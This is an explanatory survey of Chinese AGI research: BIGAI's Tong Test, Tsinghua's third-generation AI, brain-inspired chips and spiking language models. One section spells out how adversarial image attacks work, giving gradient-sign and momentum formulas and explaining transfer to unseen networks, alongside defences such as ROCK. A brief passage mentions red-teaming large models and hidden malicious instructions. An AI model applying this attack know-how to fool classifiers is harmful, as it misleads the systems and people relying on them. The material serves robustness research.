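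The test world therefore has to change as the agent acts, and it has to contain other people. Its physical part consists of quantities such as the position of a cup. Its social part is what each agent believes about the physical part, expressed as probabilities. If a child puts a cup in the cupboard and leaves the room, and her father then moves it to the table, she may still be 95 per cent sure that it is in the cupboard. An agent helping her has to keep track of both where the cup is and where she thinks it is. A written puzzle can describe the same situation, and a chatbot may solve it, but Peng and colleagues hold that only interaction in such a world can sufficiently test common sense, trust and the reading of intentions.

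BIGAI's researchers require five features of a general agent: it can perform infinitely many tasks, it generates tasks for itself, its values align with those of humans, it understands causes, and it has a real or virtual body. They argue that the number of tasks must be infinite because if 100 tasks do not make a system general, 101 do not either, and so on for any number. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap. The argument shows that generality has no sharp threshold, but a system could still be general after some large, finite number of tasks.

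BIGAI's platform can generate infinitely many tasks because it samples scenes from a continuous space. Moving a cup by a centimetre changes the starting state and so technically creates a new task. The variety of tasks matters far more than their number, and it depends on the objects, actions and rules that the designers have put into the simulator.

### How an agent gets its score

The Tong Test divides ability into vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels, which Peng and colleagues based on milestones of infant development, the judgment of AI experts and how AI has developed. Values are a sixth dimension, also with five levels, rising from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. The ordering draws on psychological theories such as Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

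To test an agent's values, the examiners give it no goal. They might leave a cup on the edge of a table and count it as evidence that the agent values safety if it moves the cup somewhere safer. But an agent might also move the cup because it likes tidy tables, or leave it there because it didn't see it. To rule out these explanations, the examiners would need a series of scenes in which safety and tidiness call for different actions, and a separate check that the agent had seen the cup.

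Each task has a required level in the dimensions that it involves. An agent's level in a dimension is the highest level of task that it can complete, so the result is a list of six numbers. In the illustration here, the levels for cleaning the table come from Peng and colleagues, and the other two tasks are invented:

| Task | Vision | Language | Cognition | Motor | Learning | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
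| Clean the table | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | – | 2 | Completed |
| Fetch the towel that someone asks for | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | – | Completed |
| Learn a card game from one demonstration | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | – | Failed |

This agent scores 2 for vision, 2 for language, 3 for cognition, 3 for motor skills and 2 for values, and has no score yet for learning. It may have failed the card game only because it could not make out the cards, so the examiners would need to give it an easier learning task before they could judge its learning. The scoring rule also does not specify how often an agent must complete a task for it to count, so one success in ten attempts could earn the same level as ten in ten.

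Six dimensions with five levels each allow 5^6, or 15,625, combinations, and every combination allows endless scenes. Peng and colleagues accept that examiners can test only a finite sample. Whoever chooses the sample therefore greatly influences the score.

If a model being tested lacks one of the abilities, an adapter adds an algorithm from the platform's library. A language model could therefore take the test with vision or movement software attached, and its score would partly measure that software.

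All this is a design, and Peng and colleagues report no scores in the article for Tongtong or any other system. The article is a Perspective, the journal's label for a piece that argues a position.

### The claim of a child's intelligence

BIGAI nevertheless gives Tongtong a mental age. Zhu wrote in the abstract of his 2025 talk at ICLR, a machine learning conference, that the Tong Test put Tongtong at the level of a three- or four-year-old. In its brochure, BIGAI claims the level of a five- or six-year-old, "after many comparative tests" (经过大量对比测试). A September 2025 feature in *Science* on BIGAI and its partners described Tongtong as having grown from a curious three-year-old in 2024 to a six-year-old in 2025, able to negotiate for better outcomes.

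BIGAI says its own team built the simulated environment, the rating standard and the test platform, and it mentions no outside examiner. The brochure leaves out the tasks, the models compared, the scores, and the number and ages of any children who took part. Without those details, nobody outside the institute can check the claim or explain how the level rose by about two years.

In developmental psychology, "the level of a five-year-old" has a fairly exact meaning. Researchers give the same tasks to many children and work out the average score μ(a) at each age a. A score x then corresponds to the age a* for which

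μ(a*) = x

The curve μ cannot be drawn without scores from children, so no age can be read from it. Even with the curve, an age would mean less for a program than for a child. Children's abilities tend to develop together, so a child with an average five-year-old's vocabulary will seldom have a baby's understanding of objects. A program's abilities can develop unevenly. It might count better than any ten-year-old but be unable to open a jar, so its average score would not correspond to any real child's abilities.

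Tests for children also lose some of their meaning when an agent's builders know them in advance. Peng and colleagues give the mirror test as an example of what their platform could host. An experimenter secretly puts a dot on a child's face and puts the child in front of a mirror. A child who touches the dot on her face seems to recognise herself. This inference works because nobody has taught her the response, but an engineer could make an agent produce the same gesture with a single rule.

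BIGAI has published scores for other developers' models. BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, the Tong Test website, ranks five of them by how often they complete eight kinds of household task in a simulated home. These tasks also appear in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025), which groups them into three domains. "Multimodal" models accept images as well as text. Averaging the website's scores within each domain gives the following results:

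| Model | Object understanding (counting, choosing gifts) | Spatial intelligence (blocks, jigsaws, buttons) | Social activity (setting tables, tidying, packing) | Average of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.1 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1 | 4.7 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 14.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6 | 4.4 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 52.9 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 20.5 |

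The models did reasonably well at counting objects and choosing gifts but almost always failed the spatial tasks, which fits BIGAI's argument that learning from text and images leaves out much of what a child can do. All five models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The assignment of tasks to domains is also debatable. Choosing a gift is classed as object understanding, although it seems to depend on what another person likes, and tidying a room is classed as social.

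The ranking includes neither Tongtong nor any child, although the tasks come from experiences of early childhood. Even a direct comparison with children would need care, because the simulator would make the tasks harder for them. A five-year-old who can finish a jigsaw by hand may do badly when she has to move the pieces with a mouse or a virtual-reality controller.

### The features in *Science*

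BIGAI cites two 2025 features in *Science* as recognition of its work, alongside a long profile in *The Guardian*. Readers could easily mistake the *Science* features for the journal's own reporting. Picciano's blog post *DeepSeek Creates Tong Tong* reprinted the March feature as a "featured article" and wrongly credited the agent to DeepSeek in its headline.

The March feature, "AI gets a mind of its own", was very probably sponsored. The Chinese version that BIGAI reprinted ends with a statement that BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence supported the article. It does not mention payment, but organisations do not normally support independent journalism about themselves. The English text beside it and Picciano's copy both omit the statement. The feature also reads like promotion, since it quotes only Zhu directly and includes no outside researcher's assessment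 of Tongtong.

It is less certain whether the September feature, "Civilization in the making", was also a supported article, because the reprint by Peking University's artificial intelligence institute in Wuhan has no support line. But it follows the same pattern. Its subtitle describes the Wuhan institute, where Zhu is chief scientist, as leading "provocative AI experiments", and the only person it quotes besides Zhu is Peng Lu, a collaborator on the project.

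Most of that feature is about moving from one agent to a society of agents. In October 2024 the Wuhan institute launched the "Large Social Simulator 1.0", which models the city's Optics Valley district using anonymised data on its 1.18 million people. Its agents represent individuals, governments, and organisations such as companies and schools, each with its own C, U and V. Zhu hopes to extend the simulation to whole civilisations and to give social scientists repeatable experiments. The feature does not compare the simulator's predictions with what later happened in the district, which would be the obvious way to test it, so it adds no independent evidence for the simulator or for Tongtong's age.

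### A standard from the people it measures

Peng and colleagues respond to the general concern about bias by promising a "standardized, quantitative, and objective" system, unlike the Turing test, which depends on a judge. BIGAI says on the Tong Test website that it wants to build the world's leading evaluation standard. Its ranking of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models is a step towards that, since BIGAI has no obvious stake in which of them comes first.

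Peng and colleagues also propose that the platform generate new scenes for every test, because an agent could otherwise learn the old ones, and that people take part in some scenes to make them less predictable. Their proposal also allows training on the test scenarios, which makes new scenes more important.

New scenes stop an agent from memorising a particular room, but its builders can still design it around the types of room, object and value that the generator uses. Tongtong and the Tong Test also come from the same theory, and both describe scenes as parse graphs and separate abilities from values. An agent with a component for choosing its own tasks has an advantage in a test that gives credit for unprompted action. Peng and colleagues listed the features they considered necessary for general intelligence and concluded in the same article that LLMs lacked several of them.

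BIGAI could let others run its test while still choosing the tasks itself. It could reasonably defend its choice of tasks by arguing that any test of general intelligence needs some theory of what intelligence is, and that a text exam favours systems trained on text. BIGAI already has eight household tasks with a common scoring method. It could publish Tongtong's scores on them beside those of children aged five and six, and have an outside team add tasks that BIGAI's engineers had not seen.

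## Tsinghua's third-generation AI: joining knowledge and data

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University objects that neural networks fail in ways nobody can foresee or explain, whereas BIGAI's researchers object that the networks have no motives of their own. A change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a network label it as something absurd. Zhang's group hopes to fix this by combining neural networks with the older tradition of AI, in which people write knowledge down as symbols and rules. They call the combination "third-generation AI".

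Zhang, born in 1935, has worked on both symbolic AI and neural networks. His Tsinghua staff profile, *ZHANG Bo*, lists a 1990 paper on heuristic search, a standard symbolic method, and several papers from the 1990s on neural networks. According to Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019), Tsinghua's researchers had been discussing the future of AI since 2014. On 13 May 2019 the university opened a Center for Fundamental Theories within Zhang's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and he announced more basic research on third-generation AI. He argued that AI for safety-critical uses had to become more robust and easier to understand. The centre's director was Zhu Jun, a machine learning researcher (not BIGAI's Zhu Songchun).

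Zhang, Zhu Jun and Su Hang set out the full argument in September 2020 in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation AI"), a review of the field for the 70th anniversary of a Chinese science journal. They published an English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, in 2023.

### What each generation lacks

The first generation is symbolic AI. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a mind works by manipulating symbols according to rules that depend only on the symbols' form. Early programs used general methods such as trial and error, which could solve only toy problems like stacking blocks. Edward Feigenbaum and others did better by giving programs specialist knowledge. Their program DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules.

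Zhang and colleagues use Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as their example of a first-generation success. Its makers drew rules of play from 700,000 games by masters and tuned 6,000 parameters of its scoring function in games against masters. Deep Blue also had an efficient search algorithm and ran on a machine that checked 200 million moves a second. Zhang and colleagues group these ingredients under knowledge, algorithms and computing power.

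Symbolic programs combine symbols, so a person can follow their reasoning step by step, and with enough background knowledge they can learn a new rule from a few examples. But most human decisions rest on incomplete information, whereas chess has fixed rules and players can see the whole position. Rules also handle uncertainty badly, and people have to enter most of the knowledge by hand. Zhang and colleagues compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project.

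Neural networks are the second generation, and they replace knowledge with data. The designer collects examples (x, y), such as pictures and their labels, and looks for the function that makes the smallest average error:

f* = argmin_θ E[l(f_θ(x), y)]

Here f_θ is a network with parameters θ, and l measures how wrong its answer is. In theory f* approaches the true relation between x and y, but only if the choice of network and error measure does not depend on the data, and the examples are extremely numerous, complete and free of noise.

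The results were still impressive. Zhang and colleagues report that error on the ImageNet collection fell from 50 per cent in 2011 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1 per cent. The 2015 figure counts an answer as right if it is among the network's five best guesses, so the true fall is probably smaller. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, without studying any human games.

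Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures of deep learning largely to the fact that real data are always incomplete and noisy. The second cause they give is that networks learn recurring fragments of images instead of meaningful parts. In one of the group's studies, a single unit in the network VGG-16 responded most strongly to a patch on a bird's head. Altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses also activated this unit, and the network classified them as birds. The group concludes that deep learning has reached sensation but not perception, because perceiving a bird requires some understanding of what its parts are.

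Their remedy is to use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together. Most successful systems already do this to some extent, so an engineer cannot tell from the list what to build. Deep Blue used data from 700,000 games, and AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go and a tree search. The harder problem is how to connect symbols, which suit reasoning, with the vectors (lists of numbers) that neural networks compute with.

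### Two spaces, one space or three

Zhang and colleagues describe three designs, which they name after the number of "spaces", or kinds of representation, that each one uses.

The dual-space model imitates the brain as its designers understand it, with a continuous space of feature vectors for perception and a discrete space of symbols for reasoning. The crucial step is "raising" (提升), in which the system uses knowledge to turn the vectors from an image into a symbol such as "dog". The machine should learn for itself what legs, heads and tails are and recognise a dog as a combination of them. Its symbols would then have "intrinsic" meaning. In older programs, the word "dog" means something only to the programmer, a difficulty philosophers call the symbol grounding problem.

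The reasoning half of the proposal draws on Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson converted the equivalent of 200 million pages of text into a structured form. For each question, it found about 100 candidate answers, gathered evidence for each, and ranked them by confidence using up to a hundred methods of inference. Watson shows that a program can reason with uncertain knowledge, but because it worked from text, it does not solve the grounding problem.

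For perception, they describe their own experiments. Triple-GAN trains three networks together. One generates images for a given label, another assigns labels to images, and the third learns to distinguish these image-label pairs from real ones. Through this competition, the labelling network learns what an object looks like from relatively few labelled examples. In another experiment, the group forced each layer of a network to use only a few active units at a time. After training on simple pictures of people, cars, elephants and birds, some output units responded to the outline of a whole object. The researchers concede that this captures only part of an object's meaning and does not separate wholes from parts and sub-parts, as raising requires. They also expect that a machine will need to interact with the world, through reinforcement learning, to acquire concepts such as eating and sleeping.

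The single-space model does everything with vectors, to make full use of the computer's speed. It first has to turn words into vectors, and the authors explain a method called Skip-gram:

p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ_c′ exp(v_c′ · v_w)

Here v_w is the vector of a word w, v_c is the vector of a nearby word c, and the sum covers all the words that might have appeared in c's place. Training adjusts the vectors to make the actual neighbours probable, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues call the result "quasi-semantic" because the vectors keep some of the words' meaning but lose much of it.

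The Tsinghua researchers tested this single-space approach on textbook questions. One question gives the system a diagram and a passage on plate tectonics and asks how many types of layer lie below the continental crust. The system picks the option whose vector is closest to a blend of the question, passage and picture. In 2020 they reported that the state of the art on multiple-choice questions was only slightly better than guessing. Multimodal models now process words and images as vectors within one network and do far better on such questions, so the single-space approach has advanced furthest at the companies that scaled it up.

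The third design, the triple-space model, combines the other two. It has feature vectors from the senses, quasi-semantic vectors and symbols, with links running upwards from sensation to symbol and downwards from symbol to vector. The group wants to pursue both approaches because scientists know too little about the brain to be sure that the dual-space model will work, and nobody knows how far deep learning can be improved. The group does not explain what the system should do when the spaces conflict, for instance when the vectors indicate a dog and the symbols rule one out.

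### How a mountain becomes a dog

The group's best-known example of fragility uses a photograph of the Alps, which the image classifier Inception v3 labels correctly with 94.39 per cent confidence. When the researchers turn the photograph into an adversarial example by adding a pattern too faint for people to see, the classifier labels it "dog" with 99.99 per cent confidence.

The attack turns the training procedure around. During training, a developer keeps the picture fixed and changes the network's parameters to reduce its error. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to increase the error. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) gives the simplest formula, the fast gradient sign method:

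x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

Here x is the picture as a list of numbers, y is its true label and L is the network's loss. The gradient ∇_x L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the picture. The attacker uses only the sign of each rate and shifts every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

A simplified calculation with partly invented numbers shows why tiny shifts are enough. Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 268,203 numbers. Suppose the network's preference for "Alps" over the alternatives were a plain weighted sum of these numbers, with weights averaging 0.0015 in size. If the attacker moves every number by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, the preference falls by

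268,203 × 0.0015 × 0.03 ≈ 12.1

These classifiers measure preference on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 12.1 cuts the probability of "Alps" from 94.39 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. If the attacker raised or lowered each number at random by the same amount, the effects would nearly cancel, and the preference would typically change by about 0.02. This is why an adversarial pattern does harm when ordinary camera noise of the same strength does not.

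For the Alps picture, the researchers used a stronger version from Dong, Liao, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It takes several small steps, ten in this case, and carries over part of the previous direction each time:

g_(n+1) = μ · g_n + ∇_x L(x_n, y) / ‖∇_x L(x_n, y)‖₁

x_(n+1) = Clip(x_n + α · sign(g_(n+1)))

Here g is the accumulated direction, μ sets how much of the old direction to keep, α is the step size, and Clip keeps the picture within ε of the original. The momentum steadies the search, and the resulting pattern is more likely to work against other networks. This makes the attack a practical threat, because an attacker can prepare the picture on his own network and use it against one whose parameters he has never seen.

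### A rule about birds

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues expected knowledge to help against such attacks but gave no worked defence that used it. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which Zhang co-authored, presents one. The system, called ROCK, follows a theory from psychology that people recognise objects by their parts.

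ROCK first uses a neural network to label every pixel as background or as a part, such as a bird's head or a dog's leg. For each part it keeps only the largest connected patch. It then checks the patches against simple rules that people have written, for example that a bird's torso connects to its head and legs. Each category c gets a score:

S_c = Σ_r N_r · match(r, c) · P_r / Σ_r N_r

The sum covers the rules r for that category. N_r is how often the link appears in the training pictures, and match is 1 if both parts are present and touching and 0 if not. P_r is the network's confidence summed over the pixels of the two parts. The predicted category is the one with the highest score.

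In an example with invented numbers, the head–torso link of birds appears 600 times in training and the torso–legs link 400 times. Both links are present in a clean photograph, with P of 900 and 700, so "bird" scores (600 × 900 + 400 × 700) / 1,000 = 820. An attacker then adds a pattern that removes the legs from the network's output and creates a false dog's head in one corner and a false dog's torso in another. "Bird" falls to 540, but "dog" scores 0 because the false parts do not touch, so ROCK still outputs "bird". To change the answer to "dog", the attacker would have to plant dog parts in the right arrangement and with more total confidence, which is harder than shifting the output of an ordinary classifier from one label to another.

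Li and colleagues tested ROCK with adversarial pictures that they had made on an ordinary network, ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage of these pictures that each system still labelled correctly under one of the attacks:

| Set of pictures | Categories | Better of two ordinary networks | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces and bodies | 2 | 69.9 | 98.5 |
| Pascal-Part-C | 10 | 29.9 | 50.0 |
| PartImageNet-C | 125 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

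The rules are clearly associated with better results, but with 125 categories ROCK still gets two pictures in three wrong. Part of its lead may also have nothing to do with knowledge. The attack patterns came from a network that classifies whole pictures, and may transfer less well to a network that labels parts. ROCK also learned from pictures with every part marked by people, whereas the ordinary networks learned from whole-object labels. To test the first possibility, Li and colleagues designed five attacks specifically against ROCK, and they report that it remained more robust than the ordinary networks. They also found that it kept its lead when they combined both kinds of system with adversarial training, the standard defence, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training pictures.

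ROCK would not have helped with the photograph of the Alps, though, because the method assumes that every object has several parts, like an animal's head and torso, which a mountain lacks.

### What else the group built

Most of the group's other defences contain no written rules. One, the high-level representation guided denoiser, subtracts an estimate of the adversarial pattern from a picture. It is trained to make the classifier's upper layers respond as they would to the clean picture. Ordinary denoisers try to restore the pixels, but the small errors they leave grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. The group's denoiser won the defence contest at NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference, and an invitational competition in Las Vegas the next year.

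Another defence combines the answers of several networks. This helps little if one picture can fool them all, so a training method called adaptive diversity promoting rewards the networks for agreeing on the right answer and differing on the wrong ones. A picture altered to push one network towards "dog" may then push another towards "lorry".

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most defences against adversarial examples rest on trial and error, and that new attacks often defeat them within a short time. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern, citing a study in which Florian Tramèr and others got round several recent defences by designing attacks specifically for each one.

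The group also tried to make networks easier to interpret. CNNVis, a visual tool, helps experts inspect how an image network works. A second method switches off parts of a network while keeping its output nearly the same, to find the small set of connections that determined a particular answer. A third guides training with topics drawn from text that accompanies the pictures, so that the network's internal features correspond to ideas people can name. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods, which look for explanations after training, may produce ones that don't match what the network does internally.

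Knowledge enters most directly in the work on Bayesian deep learning. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d:

p(h | d) = α · p(d | h) · p(h)

Here p(h) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis h before the data, and α makes the results add up to one. The designer can use the prior to encode what people already know. The system makes predictions by averaging over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probability given the data, which also gives a measure of uncertainty. Suppose three networks fit the training pictures equally well and give an unusual new picture a 99, 40 and 20 per cent chance of being a dog. The average is 53 per cent, so the system can flag the picture as uncertain, whereas the first network alone would have given 99 per cent. Averaging protects less well against adversarial patterns that transfer between networks, since these may fool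 all three.

The authors think this matters more as models grow. They mention models with up to a hundred billion parameters and warn that many settings of so many parameters will fit the training data well and then differ greatly on new data. Exact averaging over all of them is impossible, so much of the group's research concerns approximations. Zhu Jun and colleagues also developed RegBayes, which adds a penalty for breaking known constraints. In simplified form it chooses the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

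KL(q(h) ‖ p(h | d)) + c · violation(q)

The first term measures how far q departs from the ordinary Bayesian answer, the second measures how badly q breaks the constraints, and c sets the balance between them. The constraints can be logical rules, so RegBayes does join data with written knowledge, but the user has to supply the rules.

In 2017 the group released ZhuSuan (珠算, calculation on an abacus), a probabilistic programming library for this work. A researcher writes down a model that includes random quantities, and the library handles much of the inference. Zhang and colleagues describe ZhuSuan as one of the earliest open-source libraries to support Bayesian deep learning systematically. They say Bayesian methods did well in forecasting and in learning from few examples, but give no figures for either.

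### RealAI

The programme's commercial offshoot, RealAI (瑞莱智慧), sells AI security. DoNews' *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B1/B2轮融资*, a machine-generated news item, states that RealAI was set up with backing from Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In July 2026 the company announced two funding rounds totalling several hundred million yuan. Ke Yang (2026), in *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资*, lists investors including a fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group and a seed fund for Tsinghua alumni, and reports that most of the money will go to developing and commercialising "safe and trustworthy" large-model systems.

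RealAI's customers now use the kind of model that third-generation AI was supposed to surpass. Beijing Youth Daily's *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026) reports that the company uses a "red-team" model to probe the leading large models for weaknesses and also builds guardrails for them. Its chief executive, Tian Tian, positions it as an AI safety company while most of the industry pursues accuracy and new applications. The dangers the newspaper lists include hallucination, leaked data and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, which are closely related to adversarial images. The business thus grows out of the half of the programme that attacks and repairs networks, which does not depend on joining symbols to vectors.

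### The same idea elsewhere

Researchers outside China usually call this combination neuro-symbolic AI. In *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI*, Sheth (2021), of the University of South Carolina, gives almost the same history as Zhang, with a first wave of handcrafted knowledge, a second driven by data and a third that joins the two. He too expects knowledge to make AI more transparent. They differ mainly in where the knowledge comes from. Sheth points to the growing supply of recorded knowledge that people and programs extract from many sources. Zhang and colleagues also use such sources, as their interest in Watson shows, but they want the machine to form basic concepts from its own perception as well, which is much harder.

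The proposal was not new in China either. Zhuang, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2017) had already argued in *Challenges and opportunities* that joining data-driven learning with human knowledge could produce "explainable, robust, and general AI", which they called AI 2.0. Renbin Xiao compares Zhang's idea with that of another Chinese scholar, Zhong, who in 2018 proposed a "mechanistic" theory to unify the rival schools of AI. Zhang's group stands out more for its years of work on adversarial examples, which give "robust" a measurable meaning, than for the proposal itself.

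### An aim more than a method?

A sceptic could say that the 2020 paper states a goal but not how to reach it. The paper presents its central proposal, the triple-space model, in a diagram and a few paragraphs, with no algorithm, training objective or experiment. Most of the formulas concern established techniques such as reinforcement learning, machine translation and Bayesian inference, and would be the same in a paper unrelated to symbolic AI. The prize-winning defence against adversarial examples uses no symbolic knowledge, so its success is not evidence for combining knowledge and data.

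In its defence, the paper is a review, and reviews often set directions for others to follow. It also commits the group to properties that outsiders can test, such as accuracy under attack. The Tong Test has not so far offered a comparable check on Tongtong's mental age. ROCK then showed that a few obvious rules can accompany a large gain in accuracy under attack. But ROCK is far from the triple-space model. People chose the parts, labelled them and wrote the rules, and information flows only from pixels to parts to rules. In the dual-space design, knowledge is also supposed to guide perception, so that a system storing the fact that birds have legs would recheck an image of a bird if it found none.

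The English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, cites newer research on attacks and defences, but its latest reference dates from 2021, and neither version cites the transformer or any large language model. The paper was probably finished before ChatGPT appeared, and Zhang has since accepted large models as part of the way forward.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) recommends the same four elements as a remedy for the unreliability of LLMs. But Wang Meng, Wang Zhongqing, Chen Lu and colleagues (2025), in *新一代知识工程*, report from a China Computer Federation meeting that joining deterministic symbolic systems with non-deterministic language models still faces many challenges. They add that traditional knowledge bases are expensive to build and often incomplete, much the same fault that Zhang and colleagues found in the first generation.

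## Brain-inspired chips and spiking language models

Shi Luping's group at Tsinghua also wants to combine two traditions of AI, but in hardware. Its Tianjic chip runs ordinary neural networks together with networks whose units exchange pulses, as nerve cells do. At CASIA, a team under Li Guoqi and Xu Bo has built language models that use such pulses. Both groups hope to move towards general AI by borrowing a few features of neurons, which is far less ambitious than simulating whole nervous systems.

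### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in an ordinary network passes on a number, such as 0.37, every time the network runs. A spiking neuron builds up charge and sends a pulse of fixed size only when the charge reaches a threshold. The usual simplified version is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, write in one of its forms as

v_(t+1) = λ · v_t − V_th · s_t + x_(t+1)

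s_t = 1 if v_t ≥ V_th, otherwise 0

Here v_t is the charge at time step t, x is the incoming signal and s is the spike. λ, which is below one, is the share of the charge that remains from one step to the next, so the neuron slowly leaks charge. V_th is the threshold, and each spike reduces the charge by that amount.

If the threshold is 1, λ is 0.9 and the neuron receives 0.4 at every step, its charge is 0.4 after one step, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.76 after two and 1.08 after three, so it fires. The charge then drops to 0.9 × 1.08 − 1 + 0.4, or about 0.38, and crosses the threshold again three steps after the first spike. With an input of 0.08, the charge never rises above 0.8, the level at which the neuron leaks as much as it receives, so it never fires. Stronger inputs therefore produce more frequent spikes, so a stream of identical pulses can represent a number by its frequency.

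### What silence could save

An ordinary unit multiplies each incoming number by the strength, or weight, of its connection and adds up the results. Spikes remove the need for multiplication because the hardware adds the weight when a spike arrives and otherwise does nothing, which engineers call event-driven computation. Pan and colleagues use published hardware figures in which a multiplication plus an addition uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.23 picojoules in the coarser 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit addition alone uses about 0.03 picojoules.

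For a unit with 1,000 inputs, a tenth of which spike at any step (both numbers are invented), ordinary 8-bit arithmetic uses 1,000 × 0.23 = 230 picojoules. The spiking version uses 100 × 0.03 = 3 picojoules per step, or 21 picojoules if it needs seven steps to convey the same numbers. If every input spiked at every step, it would use 210 picojoules, almost as much as ordinary arithmetic, so the energy saving depends on most neurons being silent most of the time.

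The benefit of spiking also depends on the hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, compute in lockstep at a fixed clock rate and cannot take full advantage of neurons that are not spiking. Pan and colleagues therefore look to neuromorphic chips, whose circuits stay idle until a spike arrives.

### Tianjic, a chip for both kinds of network

Shi's group published *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* (Pei, Deng et al., 2019) as the cover article of *Nature* on 1 August 2019. It describes Tianjic, a "many-core" chip, meaning one with many small processors working side by side, made of reconfigurable blocks. Tianjic supports ordinary and spiking neural networks at once, which is difficult because they encode information differently. An ordinary network exchanges numbers, whereas a spiking network exchanges pulses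 and has to remember each neuron's charge.

According to Tsinghua University's *Professor Luping Shi's team published a cover paper in Nature*, the group built the first version of its Tianjic chip in 2015 and the second in 2017. It also wrote software that automatically translates networks for the chip. The university claims that Tianjic has 20 per cent higher density, ten times the speed and 100 times the internal bandwidth of TrueNorth, an earlier brain-inspired chip from IBM. Those are large gains over a rival in a small field, but they do not show how Tianjic compares with a GPU.

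The group demonstrated Tianjic by putting one chip on a riderless bicycle. The chip recognised spoken commands, detected and tracked objects, steered round obstacles and kept the bicycle upright, all in real time. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new type of brain-inspired chip* (2019) says that the bicycle could "even make independent decisions".

The group begins its argument for general AI by observing that mainstream AI systems each handle one task. Researchers seeking more general systems start from either computer science or neuroscience, and both approaches have strengths. But their networks need incompatible platforms, which *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* says is "retarding the development of AGI". A chip that runs both kinds of network should make them easier to combine.

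The bicycle demonstration shows that Tianjic can run both kinds of network. It is weaker evidence that combining them leads to general intelligence, because performing five narrow tasks at once does not make a machine general. The claim that incompatible hardware was holding the field back also looks weaker now, because the most versatile systems since 2019 have been large language models, which run on ordinary GPUs and contain no spiking neurons. The practical case for Tianjic is stronger. A small vehicle has little room or power to spare, so it benefits from running several networks on one chip.

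Some of the people behind Tianjic have since turned to large models, to which brain-inspired hardware was supposed to offer an alternative. Tsinghua and Beijing Lynxi Technologies, a collaborator on the 2019 paper, helped build a system that runs large models on a mixture of Chinese GPUs and brain-inspired chips. IT之家 reported on it from a computing conference in Hebei in September 2026 (*国内首个国产 GPU + 类脑芯片大模型异构混合推理系统发布，较同类国产 GPU 算力集群性价比提升一倍以上*, 2026). The builders, led by China Mobile's cloud company, claim more than twice the performance for the price of comparable clusters of Chinese GPUs. If the claim holds up, brain-inspired chips will have found a use in running large models.

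### SpikingBrain's shorter memory

Li Guoqi came to language models from brain-inspired computing. In Zhao Guangli's *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* (2026), a profile in *China Science Daily*, he objects that today's large models reduce the neuron to a point and rely on enormous numbers of such points. He says this gives them strong abilities, but also high energy use, delays, and weaknesses in memory, reasoning and continual learning. He would rather give each unit rich internal dynamics, an approach his team calls "endogenous complexity" (内生复杂性). The idea came to him in 2023, when he noticed that a language model produces its answer one word at a time, while the brain keeps updating what it remembers and lets the rest fade.

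The team's SpikingBrain models apply this first to the transformer's attention, the step in which a new token looks back at the earlier ones:

o_t = Σ_s exp(q_t · k_s) v_s / Σ_s exp(q_t · k_s)

Each token has three vectors, called the query, key and value. The model compares the current token's query q_t with the key k_s of every token up to that point, and the better the match, the more of that token's value v_s goes into the output o_t. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million. The model also has to keep every key and value in memory.

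Linear attention drops the exponential and the division. The query can then move outside the sum:

o_t = Σ_s (q_t · k_s) v_s = q_t S_t, where S_t = S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ v_t

S_t is a table of fixed size that the model updates once per token, so 10,000 tokens need 10,000 updates. A simplified example uses single numbers in place of vectors. If three tokens have keys 1, 2 and 3 and values 10, 20 and 30, then S = 10 + 40 + 90 = 140. A query of 2 gives 280, the same as adding up each token's contribution separately (20 + 80 + 180). But those contributions can't be recovered from 140 alone. The real table holds much more than one number, but its size is also limited, so it loses detail in long texts.

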